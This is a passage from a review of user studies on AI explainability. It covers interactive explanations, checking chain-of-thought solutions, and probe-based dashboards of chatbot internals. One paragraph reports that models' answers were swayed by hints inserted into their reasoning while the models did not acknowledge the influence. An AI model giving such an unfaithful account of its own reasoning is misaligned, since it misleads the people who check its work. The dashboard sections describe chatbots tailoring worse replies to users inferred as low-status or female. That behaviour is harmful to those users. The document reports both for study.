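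Yet in both crime tasks, people who had interactive explanations throughout were significantly more likely to call the model's help useful during the test than those who had static explanations throughout. The interactive groups also took about 12 minutes, compared with about 7 for the others. In the admissions experiment, more time was associated with higher quiz scores, but in the crime tasks it was associated with a better opinion of the tool and not with better decisions.

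A pilot in which fifteen people thought aloud as they worked suggests one reason. Most either ignored the controls or played with them at length, and one said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Some patterns also made no sense to participants, such as a link between violent offenses and keeping to the terms of release.

Liu and colleagues also worry that exploration reinforces prejudice. People with interactive explanations more often named age as important to their decisions in the release task, and race and sex in the reoffending task. The concern is reasonable, but race was among the three inputs most closely correlated with reoffending in that dataset, so some of these people may have picked up a real pattern. Liu and colleagues also write in their introduction that people with interactive explanations made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model, but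 they report in the results section that this difference was not significant.

### Telling a bird classifier where to look

Perhaps letting people change a defendant's age gives them the wrong kind of control. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let people change what a model attended to.

Their model names the species of a bird by comparing small patches of a photo with patches of similar photos it has stored. The static explanation showed five stored photos with the best-matching patches marked. Because the model classifies by comparing patches, this shows part of its computation. In the interactive version, users could also choose which patches the model should use, such as the beak, and see its new label and matches. They then had to accept or reject the original label, which was right half the time.

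The participants were 18 machine-learning experts, mostly graduate students, who made 1,400 decisions. They were right 72.7% of the time with static explanations and 73.6% with interactive ones. Because the study was small, the true effect of interactivity could be anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of six or seven, judging by the published spread of scores.

People were too willing to accept the label with both versions. They accepted about 86% of the right labels but rejected only about 60% of the wrong ones. With the interactive version, their success depended on what happened when they steered the model.

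| Original label | Label after steering | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.8% |
| Right | Changed | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong label | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right label | 65.4% |

People took an unchanged label as a sign that the model was right. This was reasonable, because the published averages imply that steering left correct labels unchanged about three quarters of the time and wrong ones between a quarter and a half of the time. But by this rough estimate, someone who accepted every unchanged label and rejected every changed one would have been right 64% to 73% of the time, no better than people did with the static explanation. When steering left a wrong label unchanged, this sign misled people, who accepted the label almost half the time.

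Nguyen and colleagues offer two other reasons for the result. The birds were mostly centered and easy to see, so the model was usually already using the right part of the image. The model also made mistakes that no choice of patches could fix.

### Relief from some limits, and overload from 64 birds

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, interviewed 24 people about interactive explanations of a bird classifier. The participants had varying knowledge of birds and machine learning, and each tried twelve mock-ups. These used heatmaps, bars for features such as wings, or matching image regions, and came in a static version and three interactive ones:

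- *Filtering* had a slider that hid the less important parts of an explanation. Twelve people said this made it less overwhelming.
- *Overlays* named a part of the bird, or marked where it was, when the user pointed at the explanation. Eighteen people liked them, and participants rated them significantly better than the other versions for connecting the picture with the words.
- *Editing* let users change six parts of the bird, for example from a red wing to a blue one, and see how the prediction and explanation responded. Twelve people found this overwhelming.

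Six parts with two options each make 64 possible birds. Eleven people struggled to work out which edit had caused which change, and one said it was "hard to reason about the combination of influences". To cope, participants tried one edit at a time and undid it before the next in 61 of 72 trials.

The version with editing overwhelmed many people, but 20 found editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning, and six used it to correct a misreading of a static chart. Ratings of how well each version helped people understand the model did not differ significantly.

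Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time, limiting the number of possible results, and starting with a static view that is useful by itself. They also warn that users might keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believe. The study can't show whether any of this affects decisions, because participants only had to name the most and least important parts of the bird, and the researchers did not compare accuracy. Each person had only about two minutes with each explanation.

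### Why better understanding may not help

As with the three-bathroom apartment, a person can improve on a model only if she has information the model lacks. With the younger defendants, neither people nor the models did much better than chance, so even a perfect understanding of the model would have helped little. The loan task left more room for improvement. If people working alone were right about 60% of the time and disagreed with nearly four of the model's ten predictions, as the control group's figures suggest, someone who always chose correctly between her own answer and the model's would have been right about 84% of the time, compared with 67% for the best group.

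The explanations couldn't close that gap by themselves, because they gave reasons for wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

Explanations can improve decisions without improving people's judgment. If a model is right more often than its users, they make better decisions by following it more often, even blindly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on an AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. There was no evidence that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

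Checking the facts behind an AI's recommendation may affect people differently from reading its explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the explanations more said they were more willing to rely on the AI, while those who used the underlying evidence more said they were less willing. These correlations were small and don't show which group made better decisions.

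### Measuring both in one experiment

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance from people's behavior. Attempts to improve reliance had positive effects in seven of the experiments, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Raees and Papangelis also argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

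To show that exploring an explanation improves both understanding and decisions, a study would need a static group that gets the same information and a similar amount of time. It would measure understanding with a simulation task on new cases, which participants would complete without the explanation. Participants would have to make a first decision before seeing the model's advice so that researchers could calculate both kinds of reliance. To test for an illusion of understanding, researchers would have to ask participants to rate their understanding before and after the simulation task.

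The hardest choice in designing these experiments is how often the model should be wrong. With three wrong verdicts in ten, He and colleagues had only one or two useful cases per person for measuring over-reliance. Nguyen and colleagues made half of the labels wrong, which gives far more data on how people handle mistakes. But few organizations would use a model that is wrong half the time, and people who know the error rate have good reason to be more suspicious than they would be at work. A longer experiment with rarer mistakes would be more realistic, but it would take more of each participant's time.

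## Stepping through a language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, before they give an answer. Developers adopted this practice because it makes answers more accurate, but users can also check the steps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find more mistakes in this text when they can step through it than when they read it as a block.

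### A bathroom floor in text and as a graph

The 125 participants were students at two US universities. Each checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems in one randomly assigned format. They judged whether each solution was right and, if they thought it was wrong, entered the number of the faulty step. One solution was right, and the other nine each contained a different kind of mistake, such as bad arithmetic, an invented fact or a missing step.

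One problem asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with six-inch tiles. A wrong solution might look like this (the mistake is made up for illustration):

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. 60 inches is 6 feet.
3. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
4. 120 inches is 10 feet.
5. The area is 6 × 10 = 60 square feet.

The right answer is 50 square feet, because 60 inches is 5 feet. The multiplication in step 5 is correct, so a student who notices only that the answer is wrong still has to trace the mistake back to step 2.

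In the plain text format, students read the steps as sentences below the problem. In the graph format, each quantity is in a box, and arrows between the boxes show the calculations. One chain of boxes leads from the tiles to the width in inches and then in feet. A second chain does the same for the length, and both chains lead to the area. The mistake is on the arrow from 60 inches to 6 feet. A student can compare it with the matching arrow in the other chain, where 120 inches correctly becomes 10 feet. Buttons let the student move forward and back through the steps.

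One of the two other interactive formats showed the text a step at a time. The other turned each step into a line of pseudo-code, which is simplified computer code, and had buttons for running through the lines.

| Format | Correct judgments | Faulty step located | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
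| Graph of steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive groups did significantly better than the plain text group at judging solutions and at finding the faulty step. Accuracy at judging solutions did not differ significantly among the interactive formats. The published effect size implies that a random graph user would judge more solutions correctly than a random plain text reader about 75% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

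### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

Someone who called every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. The first column of the table therefore can't show whether the graph made students better at judging solutions or just more inclined to call them wrong, since either would raise their scores.

Locating the faulty step is a better measure. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who called every solution wrong and picked steps at random would have found the error at most a quarter of the time, which is too rarely to explain a rate of 85%.

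The paper doesn't specify whether these percentages cover all nine wrong solutions or only those a student had called wrong. Graph users did clearly better either way. If the percentages cover only the solutions called wrong, text readers would have found the faulty step in roughly half of all the wrong solutions, and graph users in nearly three quarters.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted to cover all nine kinds of mistake and thought that 18 solutions, half of them correct, would tire people out. But each student saw only one correct solution, so each format had about 31 judgments of correct solutions, too few for a good estimate of how often people see mistakes that aren't there.

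These false alarms matter a lot in practice, because language models solve most school maths problems correctly. If someone checks 100 solutions, five of which are wrong, and wrongly rejects 8% of the right ones, they will reject seven or eight right solutions and at most five wrong ones.

### No sign of a time cost

In the admissions experiment, people with interactive tools took more than four minutes longer than people with static ones. Here, the interactive groups were slightly faster, most likely because the task had an end. Students had seen everything once they stepped through the five lines of a solution, while users in the admissions experiment could keep changing the fifteen attributes in an applicant's profile.

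No two formats differed significantly in time. If the published standard deviations of about 40 seconds describe differences between students, graph users could plausibly have been anywhere from 28 seconds faster to 14 seconds slower per problem. So the data don't show that interactive formats save time, but they make a large slowdown unlikely.

The paper also reports a significant *overall* difference in time, which is probably a mistake. It gives the same test statistic, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging solutions, locating steps and time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never give identical results. The comparisons between pairs of formats suggest that the statistic fits the results for judging solutions but is too small for locating steps and too large for time.

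Another published statistic, a Mann–Whitney U of 300.8 for stepped text, is impossible, because U can only be a whole number or end in .5. The graph's advantage in locating steps is large, so these errors don't overturn the main finding, but they are a reason to replicate the study.

### Were the buttons responsible?

Students with interactive formats got more than buttons. Their screens also had:

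- the problem and the solution side by side
- a short summary of the quantities in the problem
- a color for each quantity, which stayed the same in the problem, the summary and the solution

Any of these could have helped, and a designer could put all of them on a static page. No group saw such a page, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from interactivity.

Revealing steps one at a time may not have been essential. Users of the pseudo-code format, which did not do this, did about as well as users of the stepped text, one of the two formats that did. This is only weak evidence, because the pseudo-code users had buttons for running through the code.

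Students' opinions partly matched their scores. They rated the graph highest for understanding a solution and for finding mistakes. But they most wanted to use stepped text for studying maths in future, even though its users scored lowest of the three interactive groups.

### Half right, half wrong

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the closest thing to a balanced version of this experiment, with a less encouraging result. The study gave 80 people four maths solutions, two right and two wrong. The mistakes were the model's own rather than planted. One group read ordinary written reasoning. The other got separate steps, each with a stated goal and premises, and could click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it depended on. Anyone who thought a solution was wrong could explain why, and the model would then try again.

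| Measure | Plain text | Interactive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| People who recognized at least one mistake | 24 of 43 | 13 of 37 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.43 | 5.83 |

The interactive group rated its format easier to use and more useful, but judged slightly fewer solutions correctly, though this difference was not statistically significant. The plausible effect on correct judgments ranges from a loss of about 17 percentage points to a gain of about 5, so a 12-point gain like the one from the graph in the earlier experiment would be surprising.

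The counts in the second row come from a note about missing data. Based on these counts, people with interactive steps may have been more inclined to accept whatever they saw, but the difference could be due to chance (p is roughly 0.06). The evidence that people found the interactive format more useful is also weak. Schröppel used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

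The interactive solutions were about three times as long as the plain ones, partly because of hidden formatting marks and partly because each step repeated the information it needed. Schröppel thinks the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits. The model also solved the problems separately for each format, so the two groups read different solutions, and the mistakes in one set may have been harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues avoided both issues by presenting the same solution in every format.

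### Structure without interaction

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six static formats, which 50 people read in random order. In one, the model reasoned step by step. In others, it first wrote a plan or split the problem into smaller questions.

| Format | Faulty step located | False alarms | Chosen as favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
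| Simple steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan first | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured reasoning but check simple steps better. The preference is slight, with 13 votes for the plan and 11 for simple steps. The false-alarm rates also rest on few cases. They are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 correct solutions for simple steps and 5 in 24 for smaller questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The low rate at which people located mistakes after a plan is more striking, but it too seems to come from about 20 judgments.

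Each person judged all six versions of the same problem, so they probably knew the answer after the first one or two. This may be why they located mistakes in simple steps much more often than Zhou's plain text readers did. The study still gives some reason to doubt that structure helps by itself, because the graph rearranged existing text, whereas a plan adds text to read.

### Reasoning that helps a model but tires a reader

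The solutions in these experiments were short, but models built for reasoning can produce hundreds of sentences as they try an approach, abandon it and start again. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether people can follow the text that helps a model most.

The researchers started with reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, an openly released reasoning model, about questions such as which events in a person's life overlapped. Another model turned this raw text into summaries and into explanations of the answer. A simple program produced a fourth kind by picking out the relevant facts, so it was always correct. They then trained four small language models on each kind.

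Three of the four small models answered most accurately after training on R1's raw text, and the always-correct reasoning was among the least useful for training. For each kind of text, 25 people read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. Their ratings ranked the kinds of text in nearly the opposite order.

| Rating | R1's raw text | Summaries | Explanations | Always-correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
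| Own understanding of the model's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

This is a direct measure of cognitive load, which the admissions and house-price experiments lacked, and the raw text seems to have been very demanding to read. But the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports them as medians, yet the median of 25 whole-number ratings has to be a whole number. It also reports no significant difference in mental demand between raw text and summaries (p = 0.055), although a gap of 1.8 points on a five-point scale should be easy to detect in groups of this size. The differences between raw text and always-correct reasoning were significant for every measure, so the general direction of the results is probably right.

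The ratings also don't separate length from content, so people may have struggled with R1's text because it was long rather than because its logic was hard. The study measured only self-reported understanding, since nobody took a test.

Interactive diagrams might make long reasoning manageable. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, many of whom found the written reasoning too long and repetitive to follow. They then built a tool that draws the steps as linked diagrams and flags likely mistakes. Sixteen people tried it on two examples and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for helping them locate errors.

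The study had no comparison group, and the software had already marked suspicious steps, so the ratings are weak evidence about the value of exploring a diagram. A graph that works well for the bathroom floor problem may not work for one twenty times as long, and reasoning of this kind often has more than 100 steps. One participant said that once enough lines crossed, it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which".

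Another approach is to let people change the reasoning before the model answers. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), 16 people who did this reported feeling more in control, and getting more help in making sense of the output, than with a baseline system. These self-reports don't establish whether people caught more mistakes.

### When readers can't check the steps

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested people who mostly lacked the knowledge to check an AI's answers. High school graduates saw the AI's answers to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam and judged whether each was right. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

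| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a one-sided argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted wrong answers equally often, more than half the time, whether they saw the written reasoning or only the answer. The reasoning therefore didn't help them reject wrong answers, but this comparison also doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right.

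Arguments on both sides were the only addition that noticeably reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. The drop was 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about the same size, so the test needs repeating with more people. If a larger study finds the same effect, adding these arguments would be an easy improvement, because they are static text and need no special interface.

### Written reasoning is not the computation

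A language model produces text a fragment at a time, computing each fragment by running everything written so far through calculations that involve billions of numbers. Its written reasoning is an output of those calculations, so it is not a white-box explanation in the strict sense, although it seems to show how the model reached its answer. To show the calculations themselves, a display would have to draw on activity inside the model.

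Each written step becomes part of the input for whatever the model writes next, so the steps can affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models and compared their answers with those they gave without hints. It reports that the hints affected the answers but the models did not acknowledge this.

The written reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines such cases in grade-school maths, and notes that published training methods mostly reward models for a correct final answer rather than for sound steps. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), by contrast, a small model trained on correct reasoning wrote correct steps followed by a wrong answer in up to 51.8% of cases on one set of questions.

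Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps a model depends on. They deleted one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the model had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick which of four sentences the model had depended on, in 50 questions.

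Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. None reached 50%, and spending longer on a question did not help. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

One question concerns a man who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The later sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began working out what to find first. Deleting the earlier sentence that states the numbers made no difference, though most readers would expect it to, presumably because the numbers were still in the problem.

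This example also shows a limit of the test. Deleting the remark changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily how it calculated the distance or what answer it reached. A reader who thinks the answer depends on the numbers in the problem is right about something more important than the remark's effect on the text. The result is strong evidence that people can't predict how a model's text will change when a sentence is missing, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why it gave its answer.

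Zhou's students faced neither question. The creators of an existing dataset had planted the mistakes in the solutions, and a language model then converted the solutions into the four formats. The students had to find the mistakes and never had to predict what a model would do with a new problem. Their higher scores are good evidence that a well-designed display helps people find a faulty step, but the scores don't measure objective understanding of the model.

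## Showing users what a chatbot represents internally

A language model's written reasoning is a weak guide to how it produces its answers, so some researchers have built displays from its internal calculations. The model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list in each of its layers before selecting the next fragment. People can't interpret these numbers by eye, but software can translate some of them into a readable statement, such as a guess about the user's age.

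A display like this is only partly a white-box explanation. It shows an intermediate result, such as an estimate of the user's age, but not how the model uses that estimate to produce its reply. The visible weights in the house-price experiments showed the whole calculation.

### How a probe turns an activation into a guess

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a display of what a chatbot had inferred about its user. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly released model far weaker than current ones.

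The display relies on linear probes. A linear probe is a small scoring model, much like the landlord's, except that its inputs are the numbers in an activation. To make a probe that detects older adults, the researchers went through these steps:

1. They had language models write thousands of conversations between a chatbot and users of various ages.
2. They fed each conversation to the chatbot, added the words "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activation at the end, a list of 5,120 numbers.
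3. They fitted a weight to each of the 5,120 positions, so that the weighted sum was high for older adults and low for everyone else.

The probe converts a new activation x into a probability p using its weights θ:

p = σ(x · θ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x · θ is the weighted sum, and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. If an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the probe would estimate about a 75% chance that the user is an older adult.

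The best probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status were right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations that the researchers had held back from training. Probes trained without the added sentence prompting the chatbot to guess did nearly as well (91% to 96%), so the chatbot apparently represented these attributes even without that prompt.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Chen and colleagues changed the activations and watched the replies:

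new activation = x + N × v

Here v is a direction, such as the one for high socioeconomic status, and N sets how far to push. GPT-4 then compared pairs of replies produced with opposite settings and matched them to the right settings for 93% to 100% of the test questions. In one case the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it said there were no direct flights when the user's status was set to low.

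The researchers used one set of probes for the display and another for the controls, because the probes that were most accurate at reading the attributes were not the most reliable for changing replies.

### Nineteen people and a dashboard

The dashboard appeared beside an ordinary chat window. It showed the chatbot's top guess for each of the four attributes, with a percentage that updated as the conversation went on. Users could pin a guess at 0% or 100%, and the chatbot then answered again on that basis.

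Nineteen people asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Most were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates. Each person used the plain chatbot, one with the display, and one with both the display and the controls, apparently in that order.

Seven participants said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and some were surprised that the chatbot represented them internally at all. Nearly half noticed biased replies, often by using the controls. One man had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he used the controls to set his status to low, the itinerary shrank to eight days, which the display alone could not have shown him. However, chatbots can answer the same question differently by chance, so comparing two replies is an unreliable way to find bias.

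The effect on trust depended on what people saw. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the chatbot's guesses about them were right. Others lost trust when they discovered stereotyped replies. One of them, a woman, got better answers after setting her gender to male.

Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. Some of the discomfort came from wrong guesses. After six messages, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over whole conversations, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%), though the sample is too small to establish a difference. The dashboard classified one woman as male after she said she didn't own any dresses.

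Chen and colleagues did not test objective understanding, compare times or ask people to rate how well they understood the chatbot. In the closest item on their questionnaire, they asked whether replies had changed as expected after a click.

Participants used the display without the controls, but they filled in questionnaires only after the plain chatbot and after the full version. They were significantly more willing to use the full version in future, but it's unclear from the ratings whether the display or the controls caused this.

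### Finding a direction for empathy

People who create their own chatbots usually write a few sentences of instructions, called a system prompt, then chat with the bot to find out what personality it has. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) introduces a chart that shows, before the conversation starts, the personality predicted from the model's activations.

They did not train probes for this. They calculated a direction for each trait by subtraction, as follows for empathy:

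1. A language model wrote five pairs of opposite instructions, such as responding with compassion or with detachment. It also wrote 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job.
2. The chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, responded to every situation under every instruction, which produced 400 replies.
3. Another language model checked the replies, and the researchers dropped those that did not show the intended trait.
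4. The researchers averaged the activations for the empathetic replies, did the same for the unempathetic ones, and subtracted the second average from the first.

The result, b, is the trait direction. The score for a new system prompt measures how far its activation, a, extends along that direction:

score = (a · b) / |b|²

If activations had only two numbers and the two averages were (5, 2) and (1, −1), b would be (5, 2) − (1, −1) = (4, 3). A system prompt with the activation (2, 1) would score (2 × 4 + 1 × 3) / (4² + 3²) = 0.44. The researchers divided each score by the highest one they could produce with extreme prompts. If that highest score were 0.88, the chart would show this chatbot as 50% empathetic.

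To validate the scores, the researchers generated prompts that asked for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the eight traits, including empathy and toxicity. It explained a little over half for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. This test measures how well a score matches what a prompt asks for, which may differ from how the chatbot behaves in a long conversation.

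### Predictions made before seeing the chart

Eighty people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted the chatbot's traits. Then 42 of them saw the chart, and the other 38 saw a list of trait definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could revise their prompt.

The predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyze. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and funny, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues conclude that users systematically misjudge how their chatbots will behave.

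That conclusion is too strong. The 15 traits are opposite ends of eight scales, so expecting too much honesty and too little sycophancy may be one error counted twice. People also couldn't know what 50% empathetic meant, because it depended on the researchers' extreme prompts. Comparing people with each other is fairer, and those who expected more of a trait did get more of it for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy.

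Both groups predicted the traits before the chart appeared, and nobody predicted them again afterward. These predictions were the only measure of objective understanding, so the experiment can't show whether the chart improved it. The table lists what the researchers compared at the end.

| Measure | With chart | Without chart |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 |
| Satisfaction with its character (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 |
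| Versions of the system prompt | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Messages | 8.19 | 9.13 |

Only the difference in trust was significant (p = 0.042), and the chart may not have caused it. The chart group was already slightly, though not significantly, more trusting at the start, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). The final chatbots had similar traits in both groups. People who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but were no more confident than the others that they could predict unintended behavior.

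The study doesn't usefully measure how much time the display adds, because everyone chatted for ten minutes. It tested the display without direct control, so users could change a trait only by rewriting their prompt, which both groups could do.

### A chart that follows the conversation

The same researchers filled some of these gaps in a larger experiment. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used a bigger model, six traits and 246 people. Everyone first chatted for ten minutes without a display. For a second ten-minute chat, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

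- 81 people saw only a list of traits.
- 85 people saw a static chart of the scores for the system prompt.
- 80 people saw a chart that updated after every message, with a history of each trait and signals that marked the largest change.

Before and after each chat, participants rated the chatbot on every trait. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and measured how far they were from the model's internal scores, averaged over the conversation.

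People with either chart came closer to the scores than people without one (p = 0.008), and those with the updating chart came closer than those with the static one (p = 0.037). The gains were small. Judging by the spread of errors in the first chat, having a chart reduced a typical error of about 0.67 by roughly 0.06. Everyone had the same time to chat, so extra time can't explain the result. The updating chart also added a history and signals, so it is unclear which feature helped. Participants rated the static chart clearer.

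Participants' ratings of their own predictive ability rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale in the group without a chart (p = 0.046) and did not rise significantly in the other groups. Karny and colleagues suggest that the charts limited overconfidence, which is possible, but they don't report testing whether the change differed between the groups.

### Is the chart right about the chatbot?

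The chart displayed the same internal scores that the researchers used to mark people's ratings. Participants filled in the final ratings within the chat interface, apparently with the chart still beside them. The form asked for each trait's "activation level". Karny and colleagues argue that people could not simply copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation. But someone who can see every score on a chart can estimate the average by eye, while people without a chart had to guess what the scale meant. The experiment shows that people can use the chart to estimate the scores, but not that they could predict the chatbot's behavior without the chart.

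It is also unclear whether the scores are a better guide to behavior than people's own impressions. One participant ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The researchers present this as a large error because the internal score was negative after every message, but they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. An internal score might reveal something the text hides, or it might be inaccurate.

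In the first chat, people's ratings were further from the scores after they had talked to the chatbot than before. The researchers take this as a sign that reading replies doesn't help people understand the model. It could equally mean that the scores poorly reflect what the replies are like. Having independent readers rate the conversations could show which explanation is right, but in this study people checked only the system prompts used for validation.

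### Moving the Eiffel Tower into a sentence about the Colosseum

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tested what people learn about how language models work. In the study, 18 computer science students used interactive displays of a model's internals with AI-written explanations. Even novices answered 95% of the quiz questions correctly. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the displays helped or the questions were easy.

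*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) did include a comparison group. The tool translates the activation at each layer into the closest words and lets users move an activation from one sentence to another. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Rome". If a user drags a suitable activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum sentence, the prediction changes to "Paris". The user has then shown that the answer depended on information in that activation, which they could not have established by reading the translated words alone.

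The researchers randomly assigned 61 people without formal AI training to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand, median (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |

Only the difference in mental demand was significant. The plausible range for the difference in correct answers is from 2.8 fewer with PatchLens to 0.3 more. One question used a term that only the Transformer Explainer group had been taught. People rated their understanding after the quiz, and in both groups those who rated it higher tended to have scored higher.

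The quiz tested people's knowledge of general facts, such as that models produce text one fragment at a time, but not their ability to predict an output. Both tools were interactive and showed internals, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of interactivity or of showing internals. It also tested PatchLens's display and controls together, and did not compare how long people spent with each tool.

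An earlier workshop by Lincroft and colleagues gives some support to the idea that seeing a model's internals makes people doubt their understanding of it. Thirteen philosophy students examined a model's activations layer by layer, and afterward some felt less able to explain how such models produce text. One wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". The researchers consider this a healthy correction, since the students whose confidence fell were making competent observations. But those students had also been the most confident beforehand, so regression to the mean may explain part of the drop. The workshop also had no comparison group that didn't see the activations.

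Two earlier experiments that Lincroft and colleagues describe did include static material. In one, people who used Transformer Explainer answered more questions correctly, and reported understanding more, than people who read blog posts or watched videos. The other compared interactive lessons with PDF versions of the same content. The interactive lessons improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on language models fell in every group, including the one that had no lesson. The language-model lesson let people change the words around a gap in a sentence and see which words the model would put there, but it showed none of the model's internals.
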